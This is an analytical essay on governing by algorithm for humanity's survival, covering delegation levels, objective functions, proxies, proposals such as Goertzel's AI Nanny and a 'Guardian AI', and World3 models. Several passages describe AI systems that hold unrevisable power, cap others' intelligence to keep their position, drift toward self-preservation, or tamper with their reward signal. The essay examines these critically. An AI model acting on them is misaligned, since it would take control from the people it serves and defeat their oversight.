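# Governing by algorithm for humanity's long-term survival, and the risks of optimising a society for one target

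## What it means to govern by algorithm for long-term survival

Governing by algorithm means handing public decisions, or parts of them, to computer systems. Some writers propose doing this above all to keep humanity alive over the long run, or to keep the planet habitable. A *survival objective* is a goal that ranks policies by how well they achieve either of these aims. Under *machine rule*, an AI system makes binding political decisions rather than advising the people who make them.

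Governing by algorithm for long-term survival appeals to people who think politicians neglect distant dangers. Critics reply that pursuing a single target distorts whatever the target stands for, that the target could justify forcing people to have fewer children (or more), and that nobody would be accountable for the decisions. They also worry that nobody could change the target later. The main historical case is China's birth limits, whose defenders relied on a calculation of the ideal population.

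### One decision, four degrees of delegation

A region in its third year of drought might rely on one reservoir for its towns and farms, and someone would have to cap how much water the region may draw that year. A government could involve an AI system in that decision to four different degrees.

The system might only advise. It forecasts rainfall, estimates how each possible cap would affect harvests and storage, and gives officials the results. The officials set the cap and are free to ignore the forecast.

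The system might instead draft the order itself, including the cap, the exemptions and the stated reasons, for officials to edit and sign. This gives the system more influence than it may seem, because the draft settles which options people argue about, and an official with a stack of orders to get through will sign most of them.

The government could go further and let the system decide, subject to a human veto. When the system only drafted the cap, a person had to act before it could bind anyone. With a veto, the cap takes effect on Monday unless a minister stops it, even if no minister has looked at it.

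Lastly, the system's decisions might be final. The cap it sets is law, and no official can change it. This is full machine rule, and the veto arrangement is a weaker form of it, because there too an order binds people without anyone having signed it.

An algorithm can have more power in practice than the rules give it. In Poland, clerks were responsible for reviewing a system's recommendations on how to allocate resources to maximise employment. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* cites earlier research that found they questioned fewer than 1% of them. This alone doesn't show that the clerks had stopped thinking, since the recommendations may have been good. But a system whose advice is accepted 99 times in 100 has most of the practical power of one that makes the decisions itself.

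### How the system would choose

To pick a cap, the system needs a way to compare outcomes. An *objective function* is the formula that gives each outcome a score. An *optimiser* is the procedure that searches for the option whose outcome scores highest.

Suppose the reservoir holds 500 million cubic metres and no more rain will fall this year. The government cares about this year's food and next year's water, so its engineers write:

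score = harvest + *w* × water left in the reservoir

Here *w* is a weight that says how much a unit of stored water counts against a unit of harvest. With some invented figures for three possible caps, the scores come out like this:

| Cap (million m³) | Harvest (thousand tonnes) | Water left (million m³) | Score if *w* = 0.2 | Score if *w* = 0.5 | Score if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 260 | 300 | 320 | 410 | **560** |
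| 300 | 330 | 200 | 370 | **430** | 530 |
| 400 | 370 | 100 | **390** | 420 | 470 |

The optimiser chooses a cap of 400 at the lowest weight, 300 at the middle one and 200 at the highest. The river is the same in every column, so whoever sets the weight, *w*, largely decides the cap. Hydrologists can help set *w* by estimating how likely the drought is to continue, but they can't work out from hydrology alone how much people should give up this year for the sake of next year.

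A *constraint* is a limit that a policy may not cross, however much crossing it would raise the score. Suppose the law requires at least 150 million cubic metres to stay in the reservoir. That rules out the cap of 400 at every weight, and at *w* = 0.2 the optimiser must choose 300 instead. A constraint differs from a very heavy weight, which a large enough harvest could still offset.

The formula also leaves out what the government wants, which is for people to have enough to eat and for the region not to run dry. Instead it uses *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for the thing wanted, in this case tonnes of harvest and cubic metres of water in the reservoir. A tonne of cattle feed for export counts the same as a tonne of wheat for the local market. The reservoir's level doesn't measure groundwater, so farmers who switch to pumping from wells can leave the reservoir full while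 they drain the aquifer underneath it. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target, is a reason to expect such gaps to widen.

In *Position*, Pérez-Ortiz (2026) calls for AI design that centres on the planet as well as people. She argues that proxies and metrics involve value trade-offs that get little sustained scrutiny. Her example is social media, where clicks, shares and viewing time are used as proxies for what users want. She cites an audit of Twitter/X which found that users did not prefer the political posts that the platform's engagement-based ranking picked for them.

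She also doubts that every problem has an optimum. Planners would call turning a wind farm's turbines to produce the most energy a "tame" problem, because the aim is clear, the boundaries are fixed and anyone can measure success. "Wicked" problems have none of these features. People dispute the aim, and each intervention changes the system it was meant to improve. The water cap starts to look wicked as soon as farmers respond by drilling, changing crops or moving away. An optimiser searches only the model its designers gave it, and the answer can reverse when that model includes more factors. Pérez-Ortiz reports estimates that automation cuts cars' operating emissions by an average of 21%, but that automated electric cars may emit about 8% more than ordinary electric ones once the count includes manufacturing, extra travel and new infrastructure.

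Designers can keep competing aims separate instead of merging them into one score. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 study of health spending in Thailand, does this and shows people the trade-offs. (Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to take the actions that earn the most reward.) In the drought example, officials would see the table's harvest and storage columns but not the scores. Every cap on the list would then be better than the others in one respect and worse in another, so somebody would still have to choose. This approach suits a system that advises, but one that makes the final decision needs a rule for trading one aim against another, whether or not its designers write that rule as a single number.

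### Three readings of survival

Now replace harvests and reservoirs with the survival objective. "Survival" has at least three readings, and they don't agree.

On the barest reading, the species does not die out. Nothing else counts: a few thousand people in bunkers would do.

On a more demanding reading, governing for long-term survival means keeping society within the planet's ecological limits, so that climate, soils, rivers and living systems keep working. Pérez-Ortiz wants designers to treat these limits as constraints in their own right instead of inferring them from effects on people, as they tend to do now. In surveys she cites, between 16% and 26% of AI ethics guidelines explicitly addressed the environment or non-human life.

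The third reading concerns humanity's long-term potential, meaning the chance of reaching a future far better than the present. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) describe their overall aim as a widely appealing and inclusive future that "ultimately achieves humanity's potential for desirable development". They list human extinction separately, among the extreme outcomes that policy has to avoid. The term *existential risk* covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so a catastrophe can be existential even if billions of people survive.

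In the drought, the importance of the water cap depends on which reading is used. No cap on one region's water will noticeably change the odds of human extinction, so an optimiser aimed only at bare survival would have almost no basis for choosing between 200 and 400, and might choose because of some tiny, remote effect. Under the ecological limits reading, the cap would matter a great deal. Under the potential reading, it would matter mainly through its indirect effects, for instance if shortages brought down a government or started a war.

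The disagreement is sharper at a global scale, such as when comparing a world tyranny that nobody can overthrow with many free states that damage their environment for decades before they correct course.

| | Species survives | Society stays within ecological limits | Humanity keeps its potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| World tyranny that rations resources | Yes | Yes | No |
| World tyranny that exhausts soils and rivers, but not to the point of extinction | Yes | No | No |
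| Free states that overshoot and later recover | Probably, at higher risk | Not for decades | Yes, if they do recover |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rationing tyranny carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next thousand years and the free states carry 3%. An optimiser working for bare survival picks the tyranny, and so does one working to stay within ecological limits. One working for humanity's potential picks the free states, because the tyranny is certain to forfeit most of that potential, while the free states forfeit it only if they go extinct or slide into a permanent tyranny themselves. If that slide were close to certain, the free states would lose most of their advantage. The comparison also depends on the tyranny being stable. One that might fall in a century leaves the potential intact, though the people living under it would suffer terribly.

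Bostrom and colleagues consider a future in which somebody invents a cheap device that can destroy humanity, and they say that preventing this could require extreme forms of global surveillance and restraint. One possible response they mention is to favour paths that give one actor enough of an advantage to stabilise the world if necessary. They tie these ideas to an inclusive future and do not argue for tyranny. The same reasons for central control would apply to an optimiser whose only objective was survival, but its formula would include nothing to weigh against them.

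Someone might choose the bare reading because it is the easiest to write down. A machine can check whether people exist, and scientists can measure at least some ecological limits. But potential depends on what makes a future good, which people have always disagreed about, and Bostrom and colleagues call their own statement of the aim vague. That makes the reading that rules out tyranny the hardest to turn into an objective function, so engineers who need a number will feel some pull towards the other two.

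### Governing AI, and rule by human experts

Governing by AI means giving an AI system authority over matters such as water, taxes or births, whereas governing AI means that people regulate the technology. Bostrom and colleagues write about governing AI. They ask how states, companies and international bodies should handle superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities, and their suggestions include researching methods of controlling it and encouraging developers to use them. A country could regulate AI strictly and never let it set a water cap. It could also let AI set the cap while regulating it little, but this would be unwise, because giving a machine power over the reservoir is a strong reason to want rules for the machine.

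Rule by human experts has a longer history. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, defines *technocracy* as a state in which power is held by experts in science and technology, not experts in politics. On his account, politicians or the people decide what a good society is, and the technicians choose and carry out the policies to achieve it. In the drought example, elected representatives would set *w* and hydrologists would set the cap. Sætra then examines an extreme case in which highly automated, opaque AI systems replace the technicians. This is machine rule by the definition above, even though people still control the goals.

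The division between goals and means is hard to maintain. Somebody has to decide whether the formula counts tonnes or nourishment, and whether it includes the aquifer, and these seemingly technical choices determine who gets water. Sætra accepts that technical issues are political too, which is why he counts delegating technical decisions to computers as a technocracy of AI. A survival objective creates another problem. If everyone must treat survival as the supreme goal and no one may revise it, then the choice of goals, which he reserves for people, has already been made.

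### What governments do in 2026

For general rules like the water cap, governments in 2026 mostly use AI to advise and to draft. Full machine rule remains a proposal.

The broadest evidence comes from the OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, a 2025 review of 200 government uses. It found AI mostly in public-facing services and internal operations, and much less often in policymaking, where it helps to process evidence, run simulations and make forecasts. The OECD warns that its sample does not represent all government AI. It also sorted the cases by activity and benefit, not by who makes the final decision, so their match with the degrees of delegation is inferred. Individual cases show a similar pattern. 24 Kanal's *Майбутнє без помилок* reports that Ukraine is testing a system that estimates who gains and who loses from government decisions, but people still make the final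 decision. In January 2026, ProPublica revealed that the US Department of Transportation planned to have AI write regulations. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes a Treasury tool that can identify regulations to rescind and can draft regulatory documents.

The exceptions mostly involve applying a rule to one person. Australia made an automated tool mandatory for classifying older people's care funding, and human assessors could not override it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The Senate has since passed a bill that would let them. Parliament and ministers wrote the scheme, but the tool's classification is close to a final decision for the person whose funding it sets, subject to any later review.

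The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. Within two years, it intends to move half of its government sectors and services to AI systems that carry out chains of actions on their own, "for autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). The Dubai Media Office later announced that the first phase covers services to citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, which suggests that the systems will apply rules more than make them, though it is early to tell. Albania went further in name when it gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and a role in public contracts in September 2025. A year later, the head of the country's procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished (ABC Color, *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra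 la corrupción*, 2026).

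## Proposals for machine rule and the argument behind them

Most proposals for machine rule for the sake of human survival come from individual writers, and several have almost no following. They still deserve attention because they share an argument, and many people who would never vote for a machine accept large parts of it.

### Machines that would steer the planet

Buckminster Fuller, the American designer known for the geodesic dome, made the earliest of these proposals. He began giving a lecture called "Spaceship Earth" in 1964, and it grew into his book *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth* (1969). Fuller compared the planet to a spaceship that had arrived without instructions. He wanted computers to take over memory work, specialist tasks and maintenance so that people could think across fields. He also wanted automation to coordinate the Earth's ecosystems as a whole, and he expected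 computers to end political deadlock. He reasoned that politicians risked too much by giving way to their opponents, but that they could all give way to a computer, as passengers do when an automatic system lands their plane.

Somebody would still have to program the computer, and Fuller wanted scientists, engineers and architects to lead a new commonwealth that would deal with population growth by managing energy use. Anker (2007), in *Buckminster Fuller as Captain of Spaceship Earth*, traces this proposal to Fuller's short service in the US Navy and to the technocratic ideas of the 1930s. Anker calls it an elitist world without politics. Other scholars see Fuller as a democrat and credit his World Game, an exercise in planning the use of the world's resources, with teaching the value of participation. By the early 1970s he was one of the most celebrated designers in America, but no government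 adopted his plan for running the world.

In her essay *Planetary Platform Automation*, Sherman argues that the world still needs what Fuller described. She uses "automation" for any process that settles a decision so that nobody has to think about it again, including natural selection as well as software. She thinks government should work more like the governor on an engine, which corrects the engine's speed as it runs, and less like politicians who depend on rhetoric and representation. She calls this "operations without operators". The philosopher John Danaher sees a threat in what he calls *algocracy*, public decision-making in which algorithms limit human participation and understanding. Sherman would treat it as an opportunity. People would still design the automatic processes.

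Her example is a planetary mechanism in which carbon output automatically sets price. Suppose, using invented figures, that a world body fixes a carbon budget of 30 billion tonnes a year and writes a rule that multiplies the charge per tonne each year by the ratio of the previous year's emissions to the budget. If emissions are 36 billion tonnes, a charge of $100 rises to $120. If they then fall to 33 billion, the charge still rises, to $132, and it stops rising only when emissions reach 30 billion. No parliament votes on the increases, but somebody chose the budget and decided what counts as an emission. If a legislature can still change those choices, the mechanism is a law with automatic adjustments. It becomes machine rule when the system also sets the budget, or when nobody can alter it.

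In *Civ 2.0*, Nossal (2026) makes the broadest political claim of the three. He argues that humanity's survival now depends on coordination rather than production or invention, and that institutions designed for a fragmented, competitive world can't coordinate well enough to handle climate change or arms races. He calls the present order "Civ 1.0" and describes paths towards an "AI-mediated" system that would align global decisions with a sustainable biosphere and equitable human flourishing. "Mediated" could mean anything from advice to command. The goal is broader than survival because it includes fairness. *Civ 2.0* is a working paper in an online archive, so it has little scholarly standing for now.

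### Machines that would police technology

Other writers worry more about dangerous inventions than about ecological limits. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposes a machine that would keep the world under control and postpone the *Singularity* while people decided what kind of Singularity they wanted. The Singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines far more intelligent than people would advance technology too fast for anyone to follow.

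His AI Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would watch the world through surveillance systems, command a huge force of robots, and be connected to factories, buildings and cars. Its programmers would give it explicit goals, and it would take the actions it calculated would best serve them. Some of these goals are popular, such as abolishing disease, involuntary death and shortages of food, water and housing. The Nanny would also have to stop the development of any technology that threatened its work. Other goals would restrict the machine itself. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or quickly raising its intelligence, and it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

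Nobody would vote on the Nanny's decisions. The closest substitute is a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. The machine would have to estimate this opposition itself, and a minority's objections would not trigger the rule, however strong they were. A "strong inhibition" also sounds more like a heavy weight in the objective function than a constraint. If so, a large enough gain on the other goals could override the majority too.

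Goertzel says the idea irritates him and asks readers to suggest a less odious but still realistic alternative. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also covers a nanny that would block the Singularity forever. "AI Nanny" has since become a label for a family of designs, though they have little organised support.

A more extreme version, the "Guardian AI", appeared on an online forum in 2024 and drew almost no discussion. The guardian would be superintelligent and would have to find and remove every existential risk in advance. An international institution with authority above all national laws would appoint and instruct it. Its job would have no end date, and to keep its position it would cap the intelligence of every other AI system and every living being, including humans.

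In the preprint *Life revolution scenario*, Tokyo researchers Yamakawa and Matsuo propose that humanity give up its dominant position to a society of AI agents, which they call digital life. Humans, as its creators, would guide this society at the start but would not stay in charge. The goal is the "survival of information", meaning that life should pass on what it has accumulated, with human life as one part of the record. This is an even more minimal aim than keeping the species alive, because it could be met without any humans if machines carried a good enough record of humanity into the future.

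### Planetary goals with people in charge

Gaffney and colleagues share these worries but want people to decide. Their 2025 article in *Nature Sustainability*, summarised in the Beijer Institute's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* (2025), proposes a principle called "Earth alignment" with three criteria. AI should speed up, or at least not obstruct, the shift to sustainable production and consumption. People everywhere should have fair access to AI tools for sustainability, without power becoming concentrated. And AI should support social trust and reliable information. Governments and bodies such as the United Nations would enforce the principle, for instance by labelling a system an "unacceptable" risk if it clearly threatened the Earth's stability. A machine with authority over the whole planet would fail the second criterion, however green its policies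 were, because it would concentrate power about as much as possible.

Pérez-Ortiz also leaves authority with people. Her guiding question in "Planet-Centered AI" is how AI can help societies understand and shape the Earth's future. For wicked problems, she wants designers to make AI easy to monitor and revise. That requirement alone separates her proposal from the Guardian AI, which is meant to remain in control.

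Unlike most proposals for machine rule, these two have appeared in an academic journal and at a major machine-learning conference. That is some evidence of their standing among researchers, but it doesn't settle whether people can be trusted to govern, which advocates of machine rule deny.

### The shared argument

The writers who favour machine rule never set out one agreed argument, but their reasoning runs along similar lines:

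1. Humanity's survival outweighs every other political goal.
2. Elected governments neglect it.
3. Only a single authority with worldwide reach can secure it.
4. A machine would judge how to secure it better than people would.
5. People can hand that authority over safely.

The case for giving a machine final authority over the world depends on all five premises. The case for a weaker arrangement depends on fewer or weaker assumptions. For example, a self-adjusting carbon charge, under a budget that parliaments can change, doesn't require the third premise in full and barely requires the fifth.

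### Survival above every other goal

Survival looks like a special goal because people need it to pursue any other, such as freedom or prosperity. Thomas Hobbes based a theory of the state on a similar idea in the seventeenth century. He argued that without a strong central power people would live in brutal conflict, so they have good reason to accept an absolute ruler, whom he called Leviathan after the sea monster in the Bible.

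Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty*, asks whether climate change revives the argument. If warming threatens to bring back a war of all against all, perhaps the world needs a green Leviathan, an authority strong enough to force people to stop destroying the conditions they live in. AI would make such an authority much easier to run. *Freedom in the Age of Climate Change*, Ritter's (2022) review of the book, recounts its opening story, in which a man who fought for the environment by violent means leaves prison after 20 years and finds that his side has won. Nature is flourishing and humanity has survived, but the green world is a prison in which smart technologies control everyone's behaviour.

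A softer Leviathan would *nudge* people, steering their choices without forbidding anything. For example, an app could list the train above the flight in every search. Coeckelbergh doubts that this avoids the problem, because steering people without their knowledge bypasses their freedom, and somebody still has to decide which behaviour is right.

Coeckelbergh's main reply is that freedom is more than the absence of interference. People are also free in so far as they can meet their needs and develop their abilities, which they can do only with the help of other people and a habitable environment. On this view, a tax or a trade rule can add to freedom overall, so societies could limit some behaviour for the climate's sake without having to choose between freedom and survival. If freedom were only the absence of interference, every climate rule would reduce it, and societies facing that choice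 would tend to choose survival.

In the 1950s Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers could coerce people in the name of a "true" freedom that the people themselves didn't recognise, and a green Leviathan could easily use this wider notion of freedom in the same way. Coeckelbergh responds by insisting on democracy. Citizens have to work out the common good by taking part and experimenting, and no collective identity comes before the individual's freedom. This rules out the Leviathan, but it requires strong democratic institutions with worldwide reach, and Ritter asks whether anyone can build them. Coeckelbergh also accepts that if societies wait too long, they may have no choice left but authoritarian rule, and he explains more about how to avoid that dilemma than about what to do once societies face it.

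Survival is necessary for everything else, but that doesn't make every small improvement in the odds of survival worth any sacrifice. People accept a small risk of death when they cross busy roads to see their friends. Hobbes's argument works best when the alternative to the ruler is near-certain disaster, but a survival objective would still apply when the gain was one chance in a billion. Some philosophers answer that so many people could live in the future that even tiny gains are very valuable. David Thorstad has argued that this reply holds only under strong assumptions, including that the risk of extinction will soon fall very low and stay there.

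### The neglect of the future by elected governments

Voters pay a fuel tax now, but much of the warming it prevents would have come decades later, and people not yet born can't vote. In the 1970s a group of writers, now usually called eco-authoritarians, concluded that democracy might not cope with such problems. The economist Robert Heilbroner, in *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), expected environmental and population pressures to push societies towards authoritarian government, though he did not welcome it. The political scientist William Ophuls, in *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977), compared ecological scarcity to a dangerous sea voyage, on a ship with a chain of command much like that of Fuller's spaceship. He argued that the greater the danger, the stronger the case for giving command to the few who know how to run the ship.

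Simanowski (2021), in *How We Are Saving the World with Digital Technology*, extends this argument to AI. He recalls that the philosopher Hans Jonas suspected in 1979 that a dictatorship was more likely to make the ecological turn, because it could impose unpopular measures without voters' approval. He also cites the sociologist Ingolfur Blühdorn, who sees the problem as built into democracy, because democracies keep the peace between capital and labour by creating wealth, which means continuing to exploit nature.

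Simanowski puts more weight on weakness of will. Many people know that their way of life is unsustainable and mean to change it, but they act like smokers who put today's cigarette ahead of their health in 20 years. They might therefore ask an AI to hold them to their own resolutions. The system would track the carbon footprint of every factory and product, and record who had used up their allowance of flights and beef. Simanowski compares agreeing to this with setting an alarm clock in the evening, which commits a person to something unpleasant in the morning. He imagines power being transferred gradually, with voters first backing parties that impose restrictions and later letting a global AI set the limits. He calls the democratic installation of a benevolent AI dictator a political squaring of the circle, and his essay is more a thought experiment than a programme.

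The alarm clock comparison is incomplete because the sleeper sets the clock for himself and can turn it off, while an AI that rations beef also binds the people who voted against it, and their children. If they could all switch the AI off when its limits hurt, it would be no stronger than the resolutions it was supposed to enforce.

Elected governments might neglect the future and still do no worse than the alternatives, so the premise also has to be tested by comparing them. Bättig and Bernauer, in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (2009), compared the climate policies of 185 countries between 1990 and 2004. Democracies made stronger political commitments, but the effect of democracy on emissions was ambiguous. Povitkina, in *The Limits of Democracy in Tackling Climate Change* (2018), used data on 144 countries from 1970 to 2011 and found that more democracy went with lower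 carbon dioxide emissions only where corruption was low. Where corruption was high, democracies did no better than authoritarian states. Countries differ in many ways besides their form of government, so such studies can't fully isolate its effect, but they give little reason to think that abolishing elections would cut emissions. Simanowski's explanation, in the case of China, is that the government wins acceptance of limits on freedom by promising more consumption.

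A defender of machine rule can answer that an AI wouldn't have to buy anyone's loyalty or want economic growth. That may be true, but the case for machine rule then depends entirely on the machine having the right goals and keeping them, rather than on the absence of elections.

### A single authority for the whole world

Bostrom made the best-known case for the third premise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures inventions as balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one day somebody may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In his central example, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from simple materials. Physics happens to make this hard, but nobody knew that beforehand.

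The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals before they commit a crime, the world can't reliably solve its worst coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would cause destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. To prevent attacks with an easily made nuclear weapon, the police would need to stop almost everyone who tried. If one person in a million wanted to use it, that would be 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, and a police force that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

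Bostrom therefore examines near-total surveillance and effective global government as possible remedies. He doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball, and he acknowledges that the remedies bring their own dangers, including tyranny. Goertzel relies on the same trend more confidently. He thinks that as technology advances, individuals can do more damage with less money and knowledge, while humans become less able to monitor them. He considers government agencies too slow to keep up, so he assigns the monitoring to the Nanny. He admits that setting one up would require either cooperation between the most powerful governments on a scale not seen today or one party installing it without asking the others.

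Elinor Ostrom collected the most important evidence on the other side. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had shared resources for centuries without ruining them, because they made and enforced their own rules. Many economists had assumed that this required state control or private ownership. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each villager send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. Anyone could count a neighbour's cows, and the villagers fined those who broke the rule. Other commons in her study failed. The successful ones tended to have clear boundaries, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that began small and grew with repeated offences.

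Eight billion people can't monitor each other's use of shared resources as villagers can, but states have sometimes cooperated to protect such resources without a world ruler. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, using trade restrictions and funds for poorer countries. Ostrom later argued for tackling climate change at many levels at once instead of waiting for one global solution.

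Whether her evidence counts against a single authority depends on the type of danger. If one person in Törbel cheated by putting an extra cow on the meadow, the meadow would survive. Ecological damage mostly builds up from many small acts like this, so a system that catches most offenders, late and imperfectly, can still work. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, one undetected person might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The third premise is therefore most plausible for the AI Nanny and the Guardian AI, which would exist to stop that person, and much weaker for the proposals about carbon and ecosystems.

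A single authority also spreads its mistakes everywhere. Yamakawa and Matsuo want a society of many digital agents because, they point out, a decentralised system can repair itself when outside events destroy some of its parts. Their argument comes from a theory of survival, and it is a reason against any single world ruler.

### Better judgement than people

Yamakawa and Matsuo give more support to the fourth premise. They argue that whoever controls powerful technology has to be the most intelligent party, or its rule will be unstable. They say humans can't keep that position for long, because a child's brain has to resemble its parents' brains, evolution tests a new design only by bringing it into the world, and a species can't borrow designs from other species. Engineers working on digital minds face none of these limits. Digital agents would also use fewer resources, since a society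 of them could switch on only the members it needed.

A more modest argument relies on existing computer models, which can compare combinations of policies that no committee could work through by hand. Pérez-Ortiz reports an analysis of Earth4All, a model of the world's economy and environment whose developers had proposed 21 global policies. The analysis found that six of them accounted for most of the improvement. If the model is roughly right, knowing which six would save a government a great deal of effort.

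The result also depends on the model and on what its designers counted as improvement. Many planetary problems are wicked in Pérez-Ortiz's sense, and she thinks trial and error isn't a safe way to solve them. Her example is drones that help farmers use less pesticide. The drones succeed when measured by chemicals per field, but most small farmers can't afford them, so they help large farms expand and spread the single-crop farming that needs so much pesticide in the first place. A more intelligent machine might detect this, but someone would still have to specify how much the livelihoods of small farmers matter.

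Confident forecasts about the whole planet also have a poor record. According to Anker, Fuller predicted a collapse around 1972 if policies didn't change. Some policies did change, so the lack of a collapse doesn't strictly refute him. But a computer built in the 1960s on his assumptions, with authority over the world's energy, would have imposed emergency measures for a disaster that didn't happen when he predicted.

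More intelligence may also be the wrong remedy. James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia theory that the Earth regulates itself like a living organism, predicted in his book *Novacene* that hyperintelligent machines would take over and work with humans to keep the planet cool, because they too could not survive temperatures above 50°C. Simanowski replies that Lovelock mistakes a problem of will for a problem of knowledge, since people already know that they need to burn less fuel. He also wonders why machines working to stop the warming would keep the humans who were causing it. If Simanowski is right that the problem is will, a machine would contribute to climate policy mainly by making people comply, and the fourth premise gives no reason to use a machine for that.

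### A safe handover

Goertzel offers the fullest defence of the last premise. He thinks people who fear a machine dictator are imagining a human one. The saying that power corrupts describes human psychology, he argues, and an AI built to pursue fixed goals has no reason to replace them with greed. Extra safeguards include the 200-year limit, the brake on self-improvement, and the instruction to listen when thoughtful people say the AI has misunderstood its goals. He concedes that the AI might misinterpret even that instruction, and claims only that having the Nanny may be less dangerous than going without one.

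But a machine could hold on to power without being greedy. *Instrumental convergence* is the tendency of intelligent systems with very different goals to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, because these help with nearly any goal. Yamakawa and Matsuo expect that even an AI initially devoted to human welfare would probably become more concerned with its own survival over time. They also describe how a system can tamper with the measure of its own success. For example, an agent rewarded when its camera reads a high number on a display could cover the display with a piece of paper showing a better number.

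Goertzel says that one argument of this kind, by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, applies to an AI competing with rivals of about equal strength, which the Nanny would not have. But staying switched on helps a machine finish its work whether or not it has rivals. The Nanny's goals make the difficulty worse. It has orders to stop any technology that threatens its work, and an AI more intelligent than itself would be an obvious threat, but it also has to hand the world over to such an AI within 200 years. Its designers would have to be certain which order it would follow.

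Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a nanny AI safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a far more powerful AI safe. If so, Goertzel loses his main reason for building the nanny first, that it would be much easier. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems that plan and act without checks pose significant dangers to public safety. They propose instead a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it, so its role in government would be limited to giving advice.

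The people who build and control the machine are a further risk. In *The Oligarch Control Problem*, the technology blogger dw2 (2025) thinks that the few humans who will control near-human-level AI deserve as much attention as the danger from misaligned superintelligence. Goertzel considers whether the Nanny's developers might secretly program it to obey only them. He suggests one deterrent might be that anyone who suspected this would probably capture and torture them for the password. He also recommends an open, international and democratic process, which sounds better but would depend on the same governments that, according to the second premise, are too short-sighted to protect the future. If those governments could design a ruler for the next two centuries with enough care, they could probably also manage long-term problems such as a carbon budget themselves.

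Goertzel gives a one-word answer, "Oops," to an imagined critic who asks what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after people had switched the Nanny on, but nobody could undo the mistake.

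## What optimising a society has looked like in models and experiments

Nobody has yet put an optimiser in charge of a real society, so the evidence on what one would do comes from simulations and from games with paid volunteers. Mistakes in these settings do no lasting harm because the researcher can start again.

### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

The best-known attempt to model the whole world on a computer is World3, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the Club of Rome, an international group worried about global problems. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) used it to produce 12 scenarios running from 1900 to 2100.

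World3 has five connected sectors: population, capital (such as factories and machines), agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later. More factories produce more goods, some of which go into building more factories. The other sectors limit this growth, because farmland runs out, resources become harder to extract, and pollution harms crops and health. But these limits act after a delay, such as 20 years for pollution in the standard settings, so the economy can grow well past the level the planet can support before anything slows it down. Modellers call this overshoot, and a collapse usually follows.

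In the "standard run", which continued past trends, a shortage of resources caused the collapse. When the team doubled the initial resources, pollution caused it instead. Better technology across the board postponed the decline until late in the century. Only a "stabilised world" avoided collapse. In one run, the team stopped population growth in 1975 and the growth of industrial capital in 1985, because they had found that neither step was enough alone. That world still eventually ran short of resources unless the team also added recycling and other technical improvements.

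World3 calculates what follows from a set of assumptions, and people compare the results, so it is not an optimiser. But it shows how simple a drastic policy can look in a model. To stop population growth, the team added a link that made births equal deaths. The model does not include police, clinics or parents who want a third child. That omission became serious when Chinese officials used a population model of their own to defend birth limits.

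Economists attacked World3 from the start. William Nordhaus called the approach measurement without data, and others objected that scarcity raises prices, which gives people a reason to find substitutes. The team replied that its scenarios were not predictions. Researchers have still compared them with real data, with differing results. Graham Turner found in 2008 and again in 2012 that the standard run fitted best. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) found the closest match with two other scenarios, one with doubled resources and one with better technology. Growth halts in both, but collapse follows only in the scenario with doubled resources.

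Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and had a computer adjust the model's parameters to fit data on eight measures. This reduced the overall error by 18%, but the adjusted model still showed a collapse between 2024 and 2030 for lack of resources. I would not read much into the dates, and the researchers themselves warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable. Some of the fitted values are also odd. The recalibration raised the share of the working-age population in the labour force from 75% to 102%, which no real country can achieve. It also made the fit to human welfare worse.

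The two sectors that decide how the collapse happens, resources and pollution, also have the weakest data. Nebel and colleagues had to use fossil fuel consumption to stand in for all resources and carbon dioxide for all pollution. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues had already noted in *Understanding Global Systems Today* (2015) that these parts of the model are hard to test with available data. On Nebel and colleagues' measure, the standard run has an error of 0.332 and the doubled-resources run 0.347, so they fit past data almost equally well. A machine ruler using World3 would have to rely on that small difference to decide whether to save fuel and metals, as the standard run suggests, or to put pollution first, as the doubled-resources run suggests.

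### How a machine searches for a policy

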